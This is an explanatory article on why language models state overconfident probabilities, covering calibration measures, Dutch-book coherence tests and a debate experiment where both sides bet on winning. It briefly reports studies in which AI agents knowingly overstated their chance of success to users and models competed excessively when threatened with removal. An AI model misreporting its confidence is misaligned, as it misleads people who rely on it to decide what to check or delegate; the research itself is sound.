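# Overconfidence in language models' probability estimates and how to test its causes

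## What it means for a model's probability to be overconfident

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state how likely their answers are to be correct when asked. People use these probabilities to decide which answers to check. A model is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher, on average, than the share of its answers that are correct. Most published tests find that models are overconfident.

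A single answer rarely shows that a model is overconfident, because a model that gives 90% and turns out wrong may have hit the one case in ten. A debate can show it without anyone judging who won, because one side wins and the other loses, so their chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had two copies of the same model argue opposite sides of a policy question, and privately asked each copy for its chance of winning after every speech. Across ten models, the average estimate after the closing speeches was 75%, so the two sides' chances added up to about 150% on average.

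What exactly has gone wrong is less obvious, and so is the reason. It depends first on what sort of number the 75% is.

### Two places to read a model's confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. These probabilities are one measure of the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can stop the model just before it gives a letter and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D. If B has a probability of 0.83, that is the token probability of answer B. A longer answer has many tokens, so researchers have to combine their probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long.

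A model can also state its probability in text when asked, as "90%", "9 out of 10" or "very high". This is stated confidence, which researchers mostly call verbalized confidence. It is the estimate users see, and for many commercial models it is the only one outsiders can get. In a hybrid method called P(True), the experimenter asks the model whether an answer is true and reads the token probability of the word "true".

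One reason the two readings can disagree is that a token probability measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the ones before it. A token probability can also be too low for a right answer. If a model has five good ways of phrasing the answer, each phrasing gets only a share of the probability.

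Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Accuracy was unchanged because the answers were the same. Token probabilities were below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, but above it in all 20 after the longer prompt.

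The confidence a model states also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models and reworded the request for a confidence number, which shifted the number by 4 to 8 points on average. The stated number also seems to be more than a copy of the token probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a signal inside Google's Gemma 3 model that forms right after the answer and accounts for a good part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained.

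The gap between the readings varies a lot. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) finds the two about equally good on exam questions in English, but stated confidence clearly worse in African languages. In Kim and Kang's data, changing only the context reversed which reading looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the reading used and the prompt that came before it.

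### Calibration, the gap and two scores

In a set of N answers, cᵢ is the confidence attached to answer i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is the answer's outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Of the answers that get 70%, about 70% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

P(right | confidence = c) = c, for every c

This is a property of a batch of answers. It has no meaning for one answer taken alone.

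The overconfidence gap is the simplest departure from it, the average confidence minus the share of right answers:

gap = mean(cᵢ) − mean(yᵢ)

I.e. a positive gap, usually given in percentage points, means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at each level of confidence separately. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those distances, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

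ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins b

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses the common choice of ten equal-width bins.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

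Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those given by the formula above.

Now an example. A model answers 20 questions. It gives ten of its answers 90%, and six of those are right. It gives the other ten 60%, and six of those are right as well. Average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%, so the gap is 15 points. For the ECE, the 90% bin is off by 0.30 and the 60% bin is exact, and each holds half the answers: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is

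(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 20 = 5.70 / 20 = 0.285

The gap and the ECE match here only because neither bin is underconfident. ECE measures the size of errors but not their direction. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash afterwards how likely its own trivia answers were to be right, it averaged 78%, but 91% of the answers were right. The ECE was 0.13, and practically all of it was underconfidence. Errors can also cancel in the gap but add up in the ECE, for example when a model is 30 points too high on half its answers and 30 points too low on the rest.

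Errors in the answer key also affect all of these measures. DeepSeek's measured accuracy was 86% before Meyer and colleagues checked its supposed errors by hand and found that the key had marked four correct answers out of 100 as wrong. Four such mistakes can create four percentage points of apparent overconfidence by themselves.

The Brier score has a property that matters later, when reward comes in. Suppose that answers with confidence c are right with frequency p. Then the expected score is

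p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p, so forecasters get the best Brier score by reporting their honest probability. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he writes only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

### Calibrated but useless, coherent but wrong

A model that got the same 12 of the 20 questions right but assigned 60% to every answer would have a gap and an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.24, which is better than that of the model in the example. But its confidence would not help anyone tell which eight answers were wrong.

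A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on school-level arithmetic problems, with a prompt that told it to reason step by step. It got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064. Brier saw the same problem in weather forecasting. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster with no skill can predict a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated.

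What the lazy model lacks is discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right one has higher confidence) + ½ P(they tie)

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Only the order of the numbers affects this value, so a model can discriminate well and still be badly overconfident. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) call discrimination "sensitivity" and show an example in which GPT-3.5 has a value of 0.78 but its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Subtracting a constant from every number would shrink such a gap without changing the ranking.

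The table sets the model from the example beside three others that also get 12 of 20 right.

| Confidence given | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% (six right), ten at 60% (six right) | +15 points | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All twenty at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 90% (six right), ten at 30% (six right) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 90% (nine right), ten at 30% (three right) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

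Only the model in the last row gives probabilities worth acting on. The model in the example also lacks discrimination, because its average probability is 75% for both its right and its wrong answers.

Coherence can be tested without an answer key, unlike everything described so far. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks models for three of these rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, an event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

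Philosophers explain what is wrong with breaking such rules by means of bets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. That person should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay. The buyer spends $1.02 to get $1. A set of bets that loses money however things turn out is a Dutch book. In general, with probabilities qⱼ on various events and stakes sⱼ that the other side may choose (a negative stake means selling the ticket), the payoff is

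Σ sⱼ × (1 if event j happens, otherwise 0, minus qⱼ)

and the probabilities are incoherent if some choice of stakes makes this negative in every possible case. The two debaters, with 75% each, would jointly pay $1.50 for a dollar.

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. A model that gives a 95% probability to Sydney being the capital of Australia and 5% to its not being the capital is coherent, but the capital is Canberra. Incoherent probabilities also aren't necessarily overconfident. Giving a claim and its negation 30% each is incoherent, just as giving them 75% each is, because neither pair adds up to 100%. But 30% each is not overconfident. This is a good reason to measure coherence separately, as *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) does by reporting both the profit a bettor could lock in and the Brier score for each of 15 models.

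### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists had measured overconfidence in people for decades before anyone measured it in language models, but they had not all measured the same thing. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in this literature.

Overestimation is rating one's own performance too high, as when a student thinks she got five out of ten on a quiz but got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too high against others, as when the student thinks she came top but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, their ranges contain it less than half the time.

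Hard tasks make people overestimate their own scores but rank themselves below others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. Easy tasks make people underestimate their own scores but rank themselves above others.

A debate measures overplacement, since the question is whether one side beats the other. A forecast of an outside event, such as whether a share price will rise, doesn't involve the forecaster's own performance, but it can show overprecision, in the form of probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If a model predicts its total score on a quiz, the error is overestimation. But most experimenters ask for a confidence after each question, and Moore and Healy warn that this mixes overestimation with overprecision, because being too sure that one got the item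 right is the same as being too sure of what one knows. Most tests of language models have this design, so we can't tell from a gap between confidence and accuracy on a quiz which of the two caused it. A model that bets too high in debates also won't necessarily do worst on trivia.

Moore and Healy also explain how people can overestimate their scores without being vain. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 before seeing a quiz, but the quiz is hard and the true score is 3. Afterwards, the person has a gut feeling about the score that is accurate on average but noisy. By Bayes's rule, the sensible estimate is a weighted average of the prior expectation and the gut feeling. With equal weights, that estimate is 4 on average, one point too high. On an easy quiz with a true score of 9, the same reasoning gives 7, two points too low. Models may or may not form estimates this way, but overestimation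 on a hard test is, by itself, only weak evidence that something in training favored confidence. Overestimation that persisted on easy tests would be stronger evidence.

### How a model gets its habits

Training comes in stages, and the dispute over causes is mostly about which stage to blame.

The developer first trains the network to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue a document in almost any style, which makes it awkward to use as an assistant.

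Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, and the method is still prediction: it learns to reproduce the answers it sees. Then comes training on preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write the usual training objective as

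loss = −log σ( R(x, chosen answer) − R(x, rejected answer) ), averaged over all the pairs

where x is the prompt, R is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the loss drops to 0.13. So training pushes the score of whatever people chose above the score of whatever they turned down.

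Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, where a program scores the answers and human taste plays no direct part.

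The Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The reward model's loss above, by contrast, reflects whether an answer is true only to the extent that the people choosing between answers noticed. If they tended to pick the more confident-sounding answer when they couldn't tell which was right, the reward model would learn that preference too.

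### The two explanations

According to the reward-bias explanation, models become overconfident because reward models score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Leng and colleagues argued for this explanation after attaching high and low confidence numbers to identical answers and finding that reward models scored the high-confidence versions higher. The explanation requires both steps, because reinforcement learning might not pass the reward model's bias on to the language model, or might make the language model overconfident for another reason. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention one possible reason from earlier research, which is that optimizing for preferences can make a model concentrate its probability on a few answers at the expense of alternatives. This raises token probabilities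 even if training never rewarded a confident tone.

The imitation explanation is that models are overconfident because they reproduce the way people express confidence in the training text. Xiong and colleagues suggested this as a possibility after finding that stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people talk. Their caution seems right. Multiples of five are good evidence that the model copied a format from people, but much weaker evidence about why the numbers are so high, because a model that learned from reward to state high confidence would presumably also write 95 rather than 93.7. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) addresses the question more directly by tracing stated confidence back to particular training texts.

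Both explanations trace overconfidence back to people. In the first, it comes from the habits of those who wrote the training text, such as someone who typed "I'm 100% sure" on a forum in 2012 without a language model in mind. In the second, it comes from the preferences of those who rated the model's answers, who may have written none of that text. Steyvers and Peters suggest in one place that training data may be a source of overconfidence, and in another that raters' dislike of uncertain answers may explain why models so seldom express doubt.

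The routes also overlap because developers typically build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model. Its preference for confident wording could therefore have come from the training text, before raters made any choices. In that case, the reward model would be biased and the reward-bias explanation would be correct, even though the raters hadn't caused the bias.

Imitation of the training text and reward during reinforcement learning can both cause overconfidence. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already produces at least some of the time, so the training text could supply the phrase "95% confident" and the reward could make it more frequent. The two effects could also add up. If a model is overconfident by 10 points after text prediction and reinforcement learning adds another 20, someone who tests only the base model will attribute the overconfidence to imitation,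 and someone who tests only the effect of the reward will attribute it to the reward. Each will have explained only part of the 30-point gap that users see.

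## Debates in which both sides expect to win

The main evidence on how models judge their chances in a contest comes from the policy debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran. It is strong evidence that models overrate their chances, but it gives little indication of which stage of training causes this.

### The bets

The ten models debated six policy motions over three rounds of speeches. After each speech, the model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory, and the experimenters interpreted the bet as its estimated chance of winning in percent. The model placed the bet before it saw the other side's speech from the same round.

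There were four conditions, with 60 debates in each. Different models faced each other in the first condition, and a model faced a copy of itself in the other three. One of those three had no further changes. In another, the model was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in the remaining one, each side could see what the other had bet. The table gives the average bets, and its last two columns are calculated from the closing bets.

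| Condition | Opening bet | Closing bet | Both sides' closing bets added | Gap at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 166.6 | +33.3 points |
| Self-debate | 64.1 | 75.2 | 150.4 | +25.2 points |
| Self-debate, told the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 114.2 | +7.1 points |
| Self-debate, public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 148.4 | +24.2 points |

The bets are too high, and they also rise in all four conditions. The rise is a separate mistake, because a debater that can foresee giving itself a 75% chance of winning by the end should give itself 75% now. New information can raise or lower a sensible forecaster's estimate in any one debate, but it shouldn't raise estimates on average. Between the opening and closing bets, each copy read two speeches by its opponent and wrote two more of its own, and those speeches can't have improved both sides' chances of winning.

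The third condition shows this most clearly. The models' estimates started at an average of 50.0, the figure given in the prompt, and then rose by seven points, although that figure was correct and nothing in the debate could have changed it for the average debater.

### Why no judge is needed

Call the two sides' probabilities in debate i aᵢ and bᵢ. One side wins and the other loses, so the two outcomes, coded 1 and 0, always add up to 1. Over n debates there are 2n bets and exactly n wins. The overconfidence gap is therefore

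gap = mean of all 2n bets − ½

and calibrated debaters must have a gap of zero in the long run. The formula doesn't contain the name of a single winner. It holds if the judge is wise, if the judge is biased, and if the judge flips a coin. It only fails if some debates have no winner, and even then counting a draw as half a win repairs it.

Luck also affects this test less than it affects a quiz. A well-calibrated model could look overconfident on a quiz if it happened to get unusually hard questions, but 60 debates always have 60 winners and 60 losers. The bets themselves might still have been different with other models or other motions, especially since there were only six motions.

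When different models debate each other, the argument applies only to the average of all their bets. A strong model can rightly bet 80% against a weak one as long as the weak one bets 20%, so a high average for one model does not by itself show overconfidence. When a model debates itself, its own bets have to average 50%, so models can be tested one at a time.

Prasad and Nguyen also make the stronger claim that it is logically impossible for both sides of a debate to have a 75% chance or more of winning. This is true when both chances are based on the same information. But the debaters have different information, so two calibrated debaters can both say 75% in a single debate.

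Suppose that each debater independently has a strong case half the time and a weak case half the time, and sees only its own case. A strong case always beats a weak one, and equal cases are equally likely to win. A debater with a strong case is certain to win if the opponent's case is weak and has an even chance if it is strong, so it should put its chance of winning at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. By the same reasoning, a debater with a weak case should say 25%. In a quarter of the debates, both cases are strong and both sides say 75%, though neither has made a mistake. The debates in which both cases are weak and both sides say 25% balance these out.

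So how often can calibrated debaters both be at 75% or more? Let q be the share of debates in which both are, and r the share in which exactly one is. Per debate there are 2q + r bets of 75% or more, and at most q + r of them can win, since each debate has one winner. Calibration requires at least three-quarters of those bets to win:

q + r ≥ 0.75 × (2q + r), which means r ≥ 2q

In the debates between different models, both sides put their chance of winning above 75% in 61.7% of cases. If the debaters were calibrated, this could happen in at most one third of debates in the long run.

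The paper reports 61.7% for two different shares. In the table of paired bets, it is the share of debates between different models in which both sides were above 75% (37 of 60). Over all four conditions, that share is 32.5% (78 of 240), just under the limit of one third. In the text, 61.7% is the share of all debates in which both sides were above 50%, but that total leaves out the debates in which one side was between 50% and 75% and the other was above 75%. Including them raises the share to 87.5% (210 of 240).

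The corrected figure is more dramatic but not very informative, because two calibrated debaters could both give themselves a 51% chance of winning in as many as 96% of their debates, by the same calculation as above. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence than any count of debates in which both sides expected to win.

As a debate goes on, differences in information also become a weaker explanation for both sides expecting to win. By the closing bet, each debater has read everything its opponent wrote except the closing speech, so the two sides' probabilities should have moved towards adding up to 100%. In the plain self-debates, their sum instead rose from about 128% to about 150%.

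### What the mistake costs

Suppose both sides of a self-debate estimate a 75.2% chance of winning. The winner's estimate then has a squared error of (0.752 − 1)² = 0.062, and the loser's has 0.752² = 0.566. The average, which is the Brier score, is 0.314. If both sides had ignored the debate and estimated 50%, the score would have been 0.25, which is better because lower Brier scores mean smaller errors.

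When both sides say the same probability c, the score is

0.25 + (c − 0.5)²

whoever wins. At 83.3%, the closing average between different models, this comes to 0.361. At 57.1% it is 0.255, so the drift among models told that the odds were even would have cost them almost nothing. These figures treat every debater as if it had placed the average bet. Real bets vary, and a debater that bet high when it was going to win and low when it was going to lose could score better than 0.25 even with an average that was too high.

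### Whether a bet is a belief

The averaging argument shows that the numbers are wrong as probabilities, but perhaps the models weren't giving probabilities. The prompts framed the bet in dollars, and a 60% chance of winning isn't by itself a good reason to stake 60 dollars out of 100.

It matters what happens to the money. According to an appendix of the paper the loser forfeits its bet, so a wrong bet did carry a penalty. But a penalty doesn't necessarily make honesty the best policy. Suppose a debater with chance p stakes b dollars at even money, winning b or losing b. The expected profit is

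p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

If a model's chance of winning is above 50%, its best bet is 100. Below 50% its best bet is 0, and at exactly 50% all bets have the same expected payoff. A model debating a copy of itself would therefore lose nothing on average by betting 75 rather than 50. If the winner collected the opponent's stake instead of a sum equal to its own, the best bet would always be 0. Unlike the Brier score, neither payoff rule rewards a model for reporting its honest estimate.

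Still, the models don't seem to have chosen their bets as gamblers would. When the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their opening bets averaged 50.0, though the even-money rule gave them no reason to pick that number over any other. They apparently treated the bet as a percentage chance of winning, as the experimenters did. But Prasad and Nguyen found that a model's private reasoning sometimes didn't match the confidence it gave.

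A model could also know its chances and overstate them on purpose. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tests this in a game where a user decides whether to give a task to an AI agent, based partly on the confidence the agent reports. The experimenters told the agent its true probability of success, so ignorance can't explain a false report. In situations where the theory predicts that an agent with poor odds will always report high confidence, models with poor odds reported high confidence 72% of the time.

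A debater betting in private has nobody to impress. If the high bets were bluffs, public bets should have been even higher, since a big bet might intimidate the other side, but they were about the same. However, the conditions may have differed in more than whether the bets were public. The paper's text describes even odds as only implied in the public condition, but the prompt printed in its appendix states the 50% outright. That reminder might have lowered the bets while the audience raised them. Oddly, a prompt stating 50% produced opening bets averaging 50.0 in one condition and 63.5 in another. Either the public setting or the exact wording made a difference of more than 13 points, and the experiment can't separate the two.

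### The judge and the assigned side

The prompts didn't specify who would judge the debates. Prasad and Nguyen afterwards had juries of AI models judge them, and 61.7% of the verdicts were split. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time.

This lean towards the opposition can't justify an average bet above 50%, because each debate has one proposition side and one opposition side. It would matter a great deal if the experiment relied on the verdicts. A debater that based its bets only on its side, with 72% for the opposition and 28% for the proposition, would have had a Brier score of about 0.20. A model that always bet 50% would have scored worse, although it might have judged arguments as well as any other. Not knowing the judge is also a reason to bet close to 50%, which makes bets of 75% and 83% harder to defend.

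A model's own opinions can similarly give one side of a debate an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compares how well models argue for positions they favored and for positions they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched OpenAI's o3 when both argued for what they believed, but it fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing for positions it didn't favor. If two copies of such a model debate each other, the copy assigned the side the model favors probably has a better than even chance of winning. In that case, telling both copies that their chance is exactly 50% gives the correct average but the wrong probability for each copy.

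Assigning each model a side raises a more serious worry. The prompt tells the model to argue for that side and win, so the model might still be playing the advocate when it writes down its chances, and give a higher number than it would outside that role.

Other experiments suggest that the role matters. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that models competed excessively in debates where the loser would be "removed from the platform". In interviews afterwards, the models told that they had lost tended to blame the rules for their behavior. *The Confident Liar* (2026) has one agent propose an answer and another audit it. The proposing agent's token probabilities were about 0.05 higher through the middle of their responses. This difference is small, and it might mean only that criticism is less predictable text than exposition.

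Models change their answers much more readily when they have no side to defend. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) gave three copies of one model exam questions and let them see each other's answers over three rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at rates of 0.705 and 0.726. In one analysis, discussion turned 804 wrong majorities right and 251 correct majorities wrong. So an opponent's argument can change a model's answer. But Li and colleagues didn't ask the models to estimate their chances of winning, and a model that changes its answer may still be too sure of the new one.

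To test the effect of the advocate's role, a fresh copy of the model with no assigned side could read the same speeches and estimate each side's chance of winning. If those estimates averaged 50% while the debaters' averaged 75%, the overconfidence would come from the role or from having written one of the speeches. None of the four conditions includes such a reader.

### Two changes to the prompt

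Prasad and Nguyen also ran a variant in which the prompt asked the debaters to consider why they could lose as well as why they would win. The debaters' bets rose less over the debate than usual, although they stayed above 50%.

This suggests that some of the rise comes from the model attending more to the reasons it should win than to the reasons it could lose. A model that has just written its closing speech has three of its own speeches arguing that it should win, and it has read the opponent's speeches mainly to rebut them. The reasons it could lose are in the text, but nothing makes the model collect them. Alternatively, any prompt that mentions losing might lower the bets by suggestion. One would have to check whether the prompt makes the bets more accurate or just lowers them, for example by seeing whether it also lowers a bet that was already too low.

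In the other variant, the prompt told the model that its opponent was highly skilled. It's hard to learn much from this variant, whichever way the bets move. A strong opponent is a good reason to expect to lose, so a lower bet could mean that the model used the information properly or just that discouraging wording lowers its bets. To test whether models understand the contest, a researcher could tell both debaters that their opponent is highly skilled. One of them would still win, so their bets should still average 50%, and a lower average would also be a mistake.

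### Confidence in other debates

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The ten models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their average of 75% is not an estimate for current models. Several newer experiments measure confidence in other kinds of debate, mostly on questions with a correct answer.

The closest study is *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), which had two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, discuss 10,112 questions about cause and effect. One model answered and stated its confidence, and the other criticized the answer. They could go back and forth for up to four rounds, and either could change its mind. Neither model's confidence fell below 60%, and the models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A model's confidence didn't fall when it defended its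 answer against criticism, and it often rose when the model gave in and adopted the other answer.

That resembles the rising bets in the policy debates, but two things complicate the comparison. First, Vamosi and Forkert had instructed the first speaker to be more self-confident, because the models had doubted themselves at length in early trials, so the high confidence was partly a result of the prompt. Second, some of the rise was justified. The discussion lifted DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 78% to 87% and Qwen3's from 84% to 89%, and a model should be more confident in its answers when they have become more reliable. Prasad and Nguyen can rule out this justification, because when only one side can win, better debating can't raise the average chance of winning.

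Debate may do little to change a model's confidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that confidence in the second round of a discussion correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first round, but at only 0.10 with whether the answer was right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

Models can also be overconfident before a debate begins. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models answered exam questions on their own before discussing them. Their stated confidence averaged 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong. About 75% of the 24,500 answers were right, so average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 24 points. This is very close to the 25-point excess at the end of the self-debates, but the two may have different causes, since one measures overconfidence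 about answering correctly and the other about beating an equal opponent.

One possible reason for rising confidence is that debaters count the same evidence twice. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, study how to merge the confidence of two agents into a single number. If two agents are each 80% sure of the same answer and their evidence is independent, the merged probability is

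(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

If the second agent is only repeating the first, the merged estimate should stay at 0.80. The merged estimates in the researchers' experiments were overconfident because they counted shared evidence as new, and discounting that evidence improved them. The researchers applied this formula from outside, so the result doesn't show what happens inside a debater. But a debater that treated each of its own speeches as new evidence that it would win would become more confident in the same way, even if it started at exactly 50%.

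### Games and other contests

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) has models compare their own answers with those of other models and pick the better one, without a debate. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of these comparisons, but its answer was better in 66% according to the answer key. Weaker models erred in the other direction, and often preferred another model's reasoning even when their own answer was correct.

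So models don't always overrate themselves against others, and when they do, the excess can be much smaller than 25 points. But the models in the second experiment had no side to defend, saw both complete answers before choosing, and never stated a probability. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gap.

In a game, the outcome can hide bad estimates. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece. At each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could win games despite poor estimates. It made 62 captures on squares where it had put the probability of finding the royal piece above 50%, and only one of those captures found it. Its Brier score on captures was 0.145, worse than the 0.020 it would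 have scored by spreading the probability evenly over all the opponent's pieces.

One hit in 62 somewhat exaggerates how bad the model's beliefs were in general, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the royal one, as Joshi points out. The averaging argument doesn't apply to these estimates, because they are about a hidden fact on the board and not about who will win. It would apply if both players stated their chances of winning before each move, with a draw counted as half a win. Negotiations are a looser test. Both parties can get a good deal, so their chances of success needn't add up to 100% unless the experimenter defines success as getting more than half of a fixed sum.

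### Why the result fits both explanations

Bets above 50% may have a cause other than the reward or the training text. Moore and Healy showed that people rank themselves above others on easy tasks and below others on hard ones, because they know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Writing a fluent policy speech is easy for a language model. A model might rate its own speech highly, estimate that its opponent did about as well as debaters usually do, and give itself a better than even chance of winning. Its estimates could be calibrated across contests of all kinds and still be too high in these six.

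This might explain the opening bets, but it is a poor explanation of the closing ones. By then the debater has read two equally fluent speeches by its opponent, so its confidence should have fallen, but it rose. Debates on subjects that the models find very hard would be a better test, since the bets should average less than 50% if this explanation is right.

The reward-bias explanation fits these results. Asking the models to bet on themselves would trigger their learned habit of stating high numbers. The habit needn't depend on the evidence, so it could persist through two rounds of competent opposition. The models would also have learned to follow instructions, which would explain why their opening average was 50.0 when the prompt gave them that number.

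Imitation explains these bets about as well. People who argue for a side in public usually write as though they are winning, and they are most emphatic at the end. A model that continues a debate in that style would produce high bets that rise towards the end. It might even have learned overconfidence itself from people, since human college debaters also overrate their chances.

Prasad and Nguyen's experiment can't separate these accounts because all ten models had been through post-training. A base model could help separate them, since it has never been rewarded for sounding sure. If it bet 75% against a copy of itself, reward couldn't be the reason. If it bet 50%, copying people would seem a poor explanation.

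## Checking a model's forecasts against one another

Exactly one side wins each debate, so we can tell that the bets were too high without judging the debates. The same check works for any forecasts about logically connected events, including events years away. If a model gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election, we know before anyone votes that at least one of those numbers is too high.

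### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out which sets of probabilities fail such a check. His theorem treats each stated probability as the price at which the forecaster must buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. He proved that a bettor can find a combination of tickets that makes money in every possible outcome if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated numbers.

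If some probability distribution fits the numbers, every ticket has an expected profit of zero under it, and so does every combination of tickets. A combination that averages zero can't make money in every outcome. The converse is also true, though less obvious. If no distribution fits the numbers, however subtle the conflict, some combination of tickets makes money in every outcome.

Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that the less obvious half of the theorem makes it useful for testing language models. A tester who only checks that the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100% could miss a conflict spread over a dozen forecasts, but a search for a sure profit will always find it. If the search finds nothing, no other test of the same numbers will show them to be incoherent, although they may still be badly wrong.

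*Dutch Books for Language Models* turns the search into a measure. Let pᵢ be the probability stated for event i, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i (negative if the bettor sells). Then

sure profit = max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor chooses the stakes that maximize it. The limit on total stakes keeps the answer finite. A computer can solve the problem quickly because it is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

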